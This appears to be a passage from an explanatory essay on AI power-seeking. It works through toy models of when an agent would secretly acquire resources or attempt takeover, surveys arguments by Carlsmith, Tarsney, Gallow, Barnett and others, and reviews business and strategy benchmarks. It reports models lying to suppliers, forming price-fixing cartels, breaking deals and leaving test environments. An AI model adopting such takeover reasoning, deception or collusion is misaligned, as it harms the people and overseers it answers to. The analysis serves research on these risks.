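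The pillage games suggest that others can stop an agent while their combined power is greater than its own. Whether they act in time depends on when they start and how fast the agent's share of all power grows. Suppose that share doubles every month, and the others need three months to organize. If they start when the agent has 5 percent, it will have 40 percent by the time they act, and they can still stop it. If they start when it has 10 percent, it will have 80 percent, and they cannot. If its share doubles only once a year, it grows from 10 percent to only about 12 percent in those three months.

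Slow growth gives people more time to respond, but also more opportunity to become dependent on the agent. Suppose the agent has 40 percent of the power and everyone else has 60 percent, including partners with 15 percent who rely on the agent for their income. If the partners stay neutral, the others still have 45 percent and can stop the agent. If the partners side with the agent, it has 55 percent and the others can't stop it. The partners are most likely to side with the agent when it pays them now and any harm comes later or falls on someone else.

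## When would an agent choose to stop acquiring power?

An agent may also stop when nobody could stop it, because the next lever would no longer do enough for its goal.

### When the next lever isn't worth its cost

Suppose the shop earns $1,000 a week and the agent wants as much profit as possible over the next 52 weeks. It could secretly rent a second server, which would cost $1,000, take four weeks to set up and then bring in an extra $200 a week. There is a 2 percent chance that the owner would find out, shut the agent down and give away all the profit.

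Without the server, the agent makes $52,000. If it rents the server and the owner never finds out, it makes $52,000 + 48 × $200 − $1,000 = $60,600. Allowing for the risk that the owner does find out, its expected earnings are 0.98 × $60,600 = $59,388, so the agent rents the server. Each of the other rows changes one condition.

| Situation | Expected value without the server | Expected value with it | Better choice |
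|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $52,000 | $59,388 | Rent |
| Only 8 weeks left | $8,000 | $7,644 | Don't rent |
| 20% chance of losing everything | $52,000 | $48,480 | Don't rent |
| Profit above $52,500 is worth nothing to the agent | $52,000 | $51,450 | Don't rent |

In the last row, the agent has nearly reached its goal. The server can add only $500 that the agent cares about, which is too little to justify even a small risk of losing the rest.

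Success can make an agent more careful. If the shop earned $10,000 a week, the same server would still add $8,600, but the agent would have $520,000 to lose. It would accept a risk of at most 1.6 percent, down from 14 percent. But if the value of new levers grows in proportion to the shop's earnings, the agent's tolerance for risk stays the same.

Deadlines discourage an AI from seeking power only if they are short compared with the time it takes to gain power and use it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Stolen computing power would help, but the AI has no time to steal it. Many useful tasks are short, but some, such as managing a retirement portfolio, require an AI to care about results years away.

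A limited goal also may not reliably stop an AI from acquiring resources. Gans repeats Bostrom's point that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain it has counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to check. But if it is already 99.9 percent sure, more checking can raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. It would continue only if it had to give up almost nothing, and risk almost nothing, to get the extra resources.

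### Can we predict the choice from power alone?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asked how much we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the set of "lotteries" it can bring about by choosing different strategies. A lottery is a list of possible final outcomes with a probability for each.

Tarsney represents our ignorance of what the agent wants by giving it a random utility for each outcome, favoring no outcome over another. If one position offers every lottery that a second position offers, and some others too, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might with extra money, the agent is practically certain to choose the position that offers it. The agent would even take a small enough risk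 to reach that position.

Few real choices are this simple, because most actions rule out something that the alternatives would leave open. Suppose the owner will choose one of ten suppliers by drawing a ticket, and lets the agent either remove one supplier from the draw or add two extra tickets for one supplier. The table adapts Tarsney's proof to this case and shows the agent's chance of getting a supplier it likes.

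| Agent | Removes one supplier | Adds two tickets for one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes nine of the ten | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: likes only one of the ten | 11% | 25% |

The easy-to-please agent wants the power to prevent the worst outcome, while the other wants the power to promote the best. So which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts the choice, depends on what kind of agent is choosing. Tarsney proves from cases like this that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Turner and colleagues' POWER measure gives every position a number, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of rewards.

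### Why the last steps may be the most tempting

The two agents no longer differ if one option is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because both can then get exactly what they like best. Tarsney adds that *nearly* absolute power is nearly as attractive, so we can predict more about agents that have a good chance of reaching it. In a world like today's, even the most powerful people are a long way from absolute power, and seeking more power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. We can then predict much less about what an agent will do from knowing that power is useful.

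An agent's incentive to keep acquiring power may therefore be weak when it is midway to complete control and strong when it is close. For example, an agent might value its current position at 0.60, on a scale where shutdown is 0 and complete control is 1. It is five steps from complete control. Each step has a 90 percent chance of success, and failure leads to shutdown. Each of the first four steps, if successful, raises the value of the agent's position by 0.05.

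| Steps left | Value of stopping here | Value of continuing to the top |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The agent does slightly better by staying where it is than by starting to acquire power. But if the owner gives it the first step, perhaps by putting it in charge of the payroll, it does better by continuing, and the advantage of continuing grows with every step. Its good behavior when it has little power would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave with more. This result assumes every step is equally risky. If people resist much harder as the agent gets closer to control, the last steps could be the least attractive.

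### Do random goals lead to power-seeking?

Gallow doubts that agents would seek power in most cases. In a one-off choice between two options, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is to acquire resources.

With three or more options, the agent is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain outcome, and each of two others leads to one of four equally likely outcomes of its own. The agent's expected utility for an uncertain option is an average of four random values, so it is rarely very high or very low. If the values follow a bell curve, the certain option is the best of the three 40 percent of the time, and each of the others 30 percent. Gaining power may well be one of the uncertain options, because an agent that makes itself smarter, for example, doesn't know what it will choose afterward.

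Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney looks only at the final result, so a powerful position can offer everything that a weaker one does. Gallow also allows the agent to care about how it reached that result. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to interrupt its work to take over the world.

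A reader objected that most random goals would make control over the future valuable, so most agents would gather power early and use it later. Gallow replied with little confidence either way about that case. Gallow also assumes that knowing how much an agent likes one outcome doesn't help predict how much it likes another, however similar. Agents with real goals usually value similar outcomes similarly. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one, so a paperclip machine would help it in many situations.

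### Do real agents have random goals?

As Thorstad's bank example showed, an agent can find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad adds that very few people want to rule the world, and that most would find it unappealing even if they could. An agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals might want to save the whales, for example.

In Turner and colleagues' theorems, agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state with no way out. To test these theorems, Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. By the same theorems, most reward functions now favor entering Dreamland, because it offers the most options.

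Anyone who relies on the theorems has two possible replies. They can agree that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers can remove the danger by offering it to those agents. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as much the same as being shut down. But then the number of states doesn't matter, and counting states can't show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

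The example is a good objection to arguments based on counting states, but not to every reason for avoiding shutdown. The shop agent can't sell pans in Dreamland, so it has the same reason to stay out as to avoid being switched off. That reason comes from the agent's goal and doesn't depend on a count of states.

Thorstad also objects to inferring an agent's behavior from the goals it might have had. A person choosing whether to help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of rearranging how much the person values those four outcomes would rank a crime first, but this doesn't make a decent person any more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects a capable AI with reasonably good training to learn decent values too.

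People who fear power-seeking AI mainly dispute that expectation, because they think training could easily produce the wrong goals. Tarsney takes no side on this. An AI might also strongly dislike seeking power, which no theorem about outcomes would capture. But Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about its preferences, it is just as likely to enjoy power for its own sake.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Gallow's doubts about agents whose goals are completely unknown, but argue that we can predict more by considering how people treat them. People might take what AIs produce, frustrate most of their goals and keep replacing them with better models. An agent in that position would have very little to lose by trying to gain power.

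### Weighing a bid for power against the alternative

In Carlsmith's framework, an AI chooses between its best "rogue" option, which seeks power in ways people didn't intend, and its best other option. The choice depends on the rogue option's chance of success, the AI's satisfaction with the other option, its ambition for the power it would gain, its inhibition about what it would have to do along the way, and its aversion to failure.

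Carlsmith illustrates these with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would have to lie, steal and live under a false name. To see how the parts interact, say she values her present life at 60, the money (on the run) at 100 and failure at −50, and subtracts 20 from success because of the lying and stealing. If *p* is the chance of success, stealing is better only if

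80p − 50(1 − p) > 60

so *p* has to be above 85 percent. At 50 percent, she keeps her job.

| Change to the example | Chance of success she would need |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Failure is worth 0 instead of −50 | 75% |
| She has no objection to lying or stealing | 73% |
| Her present life is worth only 20 | 54% |
| The money is worth only 70 | No chance is high enough |

An agent with some desire for power may still be safe in its actual circumstances, even if its motives are far from perfect. Developers can make it safer by limiting its options, for instance by making theft harder, or by changing its motivations. Societies prevent crime in both ways, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it's wrong.

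The calculation gets much simpler if an AI can take over the world easily and by many routes. It then has little reason to worry about failure, and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. To choose takeover, it only has to prefer controlling the world to its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on this case, which is also the one where Tarsney's results predict the most.

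An AI might reach such a position if progress is extremely fast, but it would probably share the world with rival systems and with slightly weaker ones that people use to guard against it. Carlsmith worries that this protection could fail because several AIs could cooperate against people, or could each stop following instructions at around the same time.

### Would lawful trade be cheaper than taking over?

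Matthew Barnett made a different objection in a July 2024 comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He argued that even an easy takeover has drawbacks, because fighting destroys things and any plan may fail or leak. An AI could instead get very rich through work, trade and compromise, and then buy what it wants. Barnett added that the weaker people become, the less an AI gains by defeating them, since they no longer threaten it and own little that it needs.

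Suppose a takeover has a 98 percent chance of success but destroys 5 percent of all wealth, and failure leaves the AI with nothing. An AI that attempts it ends up, on average, with 0.98 × 95 = 93.1 percent of the original wealth, so it gains from the attempt only if it lawfully owns less than that already. Barnett's argument therefore works best for an AI that is already rich, and worst for one whose strength has grown faster than its lawful wealth.

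Barnett's critics questioned both sides of this comparison. The damage from a war might hardly matter to an AI that plans for the very distant future and can rebuild. In the example, disregarding that damage raises the value of a takeover from 93.1 to nearly 98, more than the 95 the AI already has. Lawful wealth may also be insecure. If AIs came to own most capital within a few years but had no vote, governments might tax or confiscate it, and the AIs would have a reason to acquire force of their own. People could also remain a threat, however weak they were, because they could build new AIs with different goals.

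Another critic argued that an AI might have to act quickly. If it expects people to replace it soon or get better at controlling AI, its advantage is temporary and it has less to gain from trading patiently. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem, and a better argument for expecting a sudden takeover than the others. To reduce the danger, Barnett suggested institutions that can adapt to AI's growing role, possibly including legal rights for AIs.

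Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a proposal of this kind in the *Virginia Law Review*, arguing that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. They expect that without these rights, the best strategy for both people and AIs would be to disable or destroy the other, whereas with them the two could make many small trades that benefit both. If each trade is worth $10 to an AI, and seizing everything is worth $100 but ends all trade, the AI should keep trading as long as it expects more than ten further trades. It can expect that many only if people reliably keep their agreements.

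The AI also has to keep its side of the contract. Cappelen and colleagues note that countries keep the peace partly because each can hurt the other, and that people may be unable to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. In that case, a contract would protect people only while they could offer something the AI couldn't take from them or make itself with fewer resources.

An AI that trades and obeys every law could still gain power. It could end up owning nearly everything, or lobby to change the laws that protect people. Barnett's argument concerns violent or unlawful takeovers, and Barnett acknowledged that it doesn't address people handing over control peacefully.

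### Would an agent build a helper stronger than itself?

An agent might also stop because the next step would create a rival. Gans considers a case where the paperclip AI can switch on a second AI that specializes in gaining power. The second AI would use everything it took, including whatever the paperclip AI owned, to gain more power. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same control problem with the second AI that people face with AI, and it leaves the second AI switched off because it would otherwise make no paperclips.

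The paperclip AI would still build a helper that only did research, because that helper couldn't take resources by force. The helper would have the same reason not to build a power-seeking AI. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would have to get its resources through voluntary trade, so its existence would leave people no worse off.

This conclusion assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using separate AIs with their own goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist. If an agent can learn to gain power while keeping its original goal, it has no separate helper to fear, and Gans accepts that the danger then returns. Most of the things the shop agent uses to gain power, such as warehouses, also aren't agents and have no goals of their own.

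Carlsmith thinks copies of the same model are more likely than other AIs to share long-term goals, but each copy could still want power for itself.

An agent that changes itself could also lose its original goal, but this might not deter it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent may have less reason than Gans supposes to avoid changing its goals.

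The argument also fails if the agent can give its helper the right goal. Gans doubts this would be easy, even for a superintelligent AI. A helper told to collect resources, hand them over and then switch itself off might stay on in case the agent needed it again. It might then keep gathering power, using resources that could have become paperclips.

But an agent doesn't need to be certain that a helper will be loyal before building it. Suppose the agent can make 10 million paperclips alone, 100 million with a loyal helper and none with a disloyal one. It should build the helper if the chance of loyalty is above 10 percent. The better an AI becomes at controlling other AIs, the less Gans's argument applies to it.

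## What have tests of AI agents shown so far?

Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated companies, real shops and long strategy games. In most of these tests, an agent can use what it gains to gain more, so the tests show how far an agent can take this process on a small scale. There is less evidence on the separate question of whether an agent would seek power that nobody asked it to get.

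### Vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, began with one simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes an early run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought its orders had arrived when they hadn't yet. When it couldn't stock the machine, it looked for a support team that didn't exist, and after about 18 simulated days it gave up and announced that the business had closed.

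Newer models can keep a business going for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the test, in which some suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, according to Futurism, and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

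Opus 5 multiplied its money 22-fold, but this doesn't show that its gains compounded. An agent with one vending machine can reinvest only until the machine is fully stocked with products that sell. After that, the agent has little use for extra money, and even a perfectly managed machine earns roughly the same profit every day.

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 20 vending machines in places such as factories, offices and campuses. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and could choose from 1,372 products. Deliveries took three days, and each visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. Shi and colleagues ran each model three times, for 180 simulated days per run, and compared it with a fixed rule that sets stock levels from the last 30 days of sales.

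| Manager | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Multiple of starting money | Average share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 7.7 | 89% |
| Fixed rule | 211 | 5.3 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 3.7 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 3.3 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 2.6 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 2.3 | 42% |

The average daily gain in assets was smaller around day 150 than around day 30 for all five models, and in 13 of the 15 individual runs. If GPT-6.1 Sol's assets had grown by a constant percentage each day, they would have doubled about every 61 days, and its daily gain would have been almost four times as large in the later period.

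The test's design must explain part of the slowdown, since the agents couldn't buy more than twenty machines. Holidays, weather and leftover stock also differed between the periods. But the agents also made many mistakes unrelated to the limit on machines. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines empty a quarter of the time, even while it had suitable products in its warehouse. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, including 80 more units of a product that wasn't selling, when it already had 2,158 of them. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more stock than it had, corrected the mistake, and made it again five days later.

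The models also struggled with search. All five chose a less profitable mix of products than the rule did, although GPT-6.1 Sol came close. They had more difficulty keeping an accurate picture of their own businesses and learning from what went wrong.

### Companies with room to grow

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) uses a simulation with a much higher limit on how much money an agent can make. The agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a company could finish with as much as $2.2 billion, so the size of the market isn't what stops an agent that stalls at a few million.

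They tested 16 models, three times each. Only three had even one run that ended with more than the starting $1 million.

| Manager | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 |

Chen and colleagues chose the rule by trying different settings in the simulation, a kind of practice that the models didn't get. Even so, a policy of never reconsidering prices beat every model, which suggests that the agents lost a lot through their own decisions.

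The agents found ways to turn money into more money, but they couldn't do it reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its failed runs. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point, but its best completed run ended with $33,000.

The models that got better results were also better at modelling and prediction. Each group of customers responded best to a particular advertising channel, which the agent had to work out from sales records. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put more of their advertising money into the right channel than random choice would, while three of the weakest models did worse than random. The two stronger models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately.

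Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of competition. Their simulated competitor responds to the agent by raising customers' expectations, each time by 20 to 50 percent of the agent's total improvement in quality. When they removed the competitor, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is direct evidence that a response tied to an agent's success can hold back its growth, though it comes from one model in one simulation.

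Two of the three successful agents stopped growing and let their customers leave. Opus 4.8 had none left by the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Only cash on day 500 counted, so investments that would pay off after that were worth nothing. Winding down makes sense near such a deadline, but Opus 4.8 did it so early that it probably gave up most of its possible profit.

### Eight companies in one market

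Real rivals adapt more flexibly than the competitor in CEO-Bench. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight AI-run companies in the same market for 500 simulated days. Each had $500,000 in cash, and they competed for a limited number of customers. To measure a model's effect on the others, Yan and colleagues replaced it with a fixed rule and reran the market.

| Manager | Average gain or loss | Effect on its seven rivals together |
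|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | +$350,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | −$221,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | +$134,000 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,000 | – |

The other five models lost more than the rule did, and 145 of the 216 companies in the main test lost money. Astra gained only 23 percent on its starting cash, in about the time Fable 5 took to multiply its money twelvefold in CEO-Bench. The simulations differ in too many ways for us to attribute the whole gap to rivals. But no model came close to turning an early lead into control of the market.

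Astra and Sol earned similar amounts in different ways. Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity, and its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by cutting their own spending. Astra kept trimming unused capacity and stock, and its rivals saved more by spending less than they lost in sales. An agent can therefore grow without making its competitors poorer, which gives them less reason to resist.

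### Real shops

Results from real shops are much less impressive. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. A later AI-run vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices also failed, after reporters persuaded the agent to give its stock away.

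In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store on a three-year lease. It gave a credit card and $100,000 to Luna, an AI manager that runs on Claude. Five months later Luna had $60,000 left, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes the local news site SFGate. Sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. At that rate of loss, $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last about seven and a half months.

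Luna's mistakes resemble those in the simulations. It kept asking a clerk to remove a built-in electrical cover from the floor because it mistook the cover for a loose coaster. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. The clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. People also have to approve Luna's decisions, so the store tests a team of people and AI more than an independent agent.

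Some reports are more hopeful. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes strong trade at an AI-run café in Stockholm, but only over its first two weeks.

So far, the clearest growth in what these agents control has come from people giving them more. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes their expansion from one office machine to stores and cafés within a year. Andon Labs supplied the new premises, even though the first shop had lost money; the agents didn't buy them with their profits.

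### Factories and empires

Some games reward reinvestment far more than a shop does. In Factorio, a player mines ore by hand, builds machines to mine it faster, and uses the output to build factories that make more machines. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tests language models by having them write programs that play the game. In one version the models get 24 fixed tasks, and in the other they are told to build the largest possible factory.

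In Factorio, the models took the early steps of the loop, such as switching to electric drills, but failed at longer production chains such as those for electronic circuits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 15 of the 24 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Factorio joins growing list of video games doubling as AI benchmarking tools*. The models failed even without rivals in the game, because they were poor at spatial reasoning, favored short-term goals and got stuck trying to repair faulty programs. These results are from early 2025, and today's models are much better programmers, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

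In Civilization VI, players compete by building cities that produce money, science and armies, and each new city helps pay for the next. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families in 23 full games against the game's built-in opponents, with some games lasting over 300 turns. The models won three games, all by completing a space program on the easier of two maps.

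An empire's gains compound, but so do its rivals'. The models had to ask for information about their rivals' progress. A written guide told them to ask every 20 turns, but they asked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 defeats, the model didn't check in the last 20 turns, when it would have seen that a rival was close to winning. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that checking would have prevented those defeats, since the model might have had no way to stop the rival by then.

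The models also dropped many of their own plans. Andrews and colleagues tracked 142 specific commitments, such as founding a second city, and gave half credit for partial completion. The models scored 58 percent within ten turns and 63 percent within 20. They may have been right to abandon some plans because circumstances had changed. But a loop that depends on reinvestment is weaker if the agent forgets plans such as building a city.

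### Do agents seek power that nobody asked for?

An agent may not try to gain power even if it could, and it may fail if it does try. Claude Fable 5 made some attempts, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate his prices. It also tried to pressure a supplier by falsely claiming to have a cheaper offer. Yet it made less money than the older Opus 4.7 when working alone, and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 when the three competed.

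The inclination to seek power varies a lot between models. Less than two weeks earlier, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no deceptive or power-seeking behavior by Opus 4.8, although it did join price-fixing cartels. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The difference in power-seeking between two models from the same company suggests that training strongly influences such behavior, and that it doesn't simply rise with ability.

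The pattern returned in July, when Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines in a simulation. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements with its rivals, Sol two and Kimi one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed also reports an unrequested move into wholesaling. Despite breaking the most agreements, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400.

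Vending-Bench scores an agent only on its money, so the agent can be expected to pursue money. But nobody mentioned controlling a competitor's supplies, and the agent sought that control as a means to profit, which fits the instrumental convergence thesis. However, the test shows what some models do when they have one open-ended goal and no penalty for harming others, which is far from how most people use them.

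*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent's stated goal matters. Six AI agents ran coffee farms, roasters and retailers for 90 simulated days. When the agents had a revenue target, some pairs of rivals agreed to sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. If two firms each sell the other the same coffee for $5,000, both can report $5,000 in revenue but neither makes a profit, so the trade is useless to an agent whose only goal is profit.

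Fable 5 also took the artificial setting into account, reasoning that it could skip a payment to customers because they were only part of a simulation. It might treat real customers better. But it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" and later did it anyway, after noting that it could pass the agreement off as something harmless. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct based more on how easy it is to detect than on how harmful it is, but cautions against concluding much from one evaluation.

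Before AI agents could run a business, researchers had already found that goals and instructions affected their behavior. In the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, agents played 134 text adventures with many chances to gain power or harm other characters. Agents trained to collect points tended to behave less ethically than agents that chose actions at random, and telling a language model to act morally reduced its harmful behavior.

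A better test of whether an agent is inclined to acquire power would give it a small, finite task and see whether it took more money, access or computing power than it needed. None of the business simulations does this, because in all of them more is always better. There is some evidence from outside the simulations. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had left test environments and entered other systems, Reuters reported that December. Entering another system gives an agent new access, but to acquire power recursively it would also have to use that access to gain more power.

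### What the tests leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests run in simulated time. A game in CivBench takes between two and eight hours, and an agent that runs a vending business for a simulated year has no time to build up a reputation, contracts or enemies in the real world. Andon Market has run for months, but it has been shrinking. A short test also can't easily show whether a loop will slow down or keep its pace, since the two can look almost the same at first.

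The tests also leave out the ways of gaining power that worry people most. A vending agent can't rent computing power to run more copies of itself, train a better successor or lobby for a change in the law. It usually doesn't pay for the computing it uses either. In AutoVend, running GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much as running DeepSeek's model and produced about 2.9 times the growth, but the test doesn't subtract that cost from the final assets. Andon Market shows how quickly such costs can overwhelm a small business.

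No one in the simulations resists the agent as a society would. Competitors cut prices, but no bank freezes an account, no regulator investigates a cartel and no owner takes the business back. An agent that does well in these markets might do worse outside them, where people can also try to trick it, as the reporters did. Or it might do better, because real customers and partners could decide to help it.

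Software settings can change the results as much as the choice of model. Chen and colleagues used a simple program that cleared the agent's history every simulated week and kept only its instructions and notes. When they ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex instead, both took far fewer steps per day and earned less. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up that someone could fix quickly.

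A closer test of the loop would let a shop agent open new branches with its own profits, charge it for the computing power it uses, and allow its competitors to combine or complain to a regulator. It would also have to run long enough for the agent's power to double several times.
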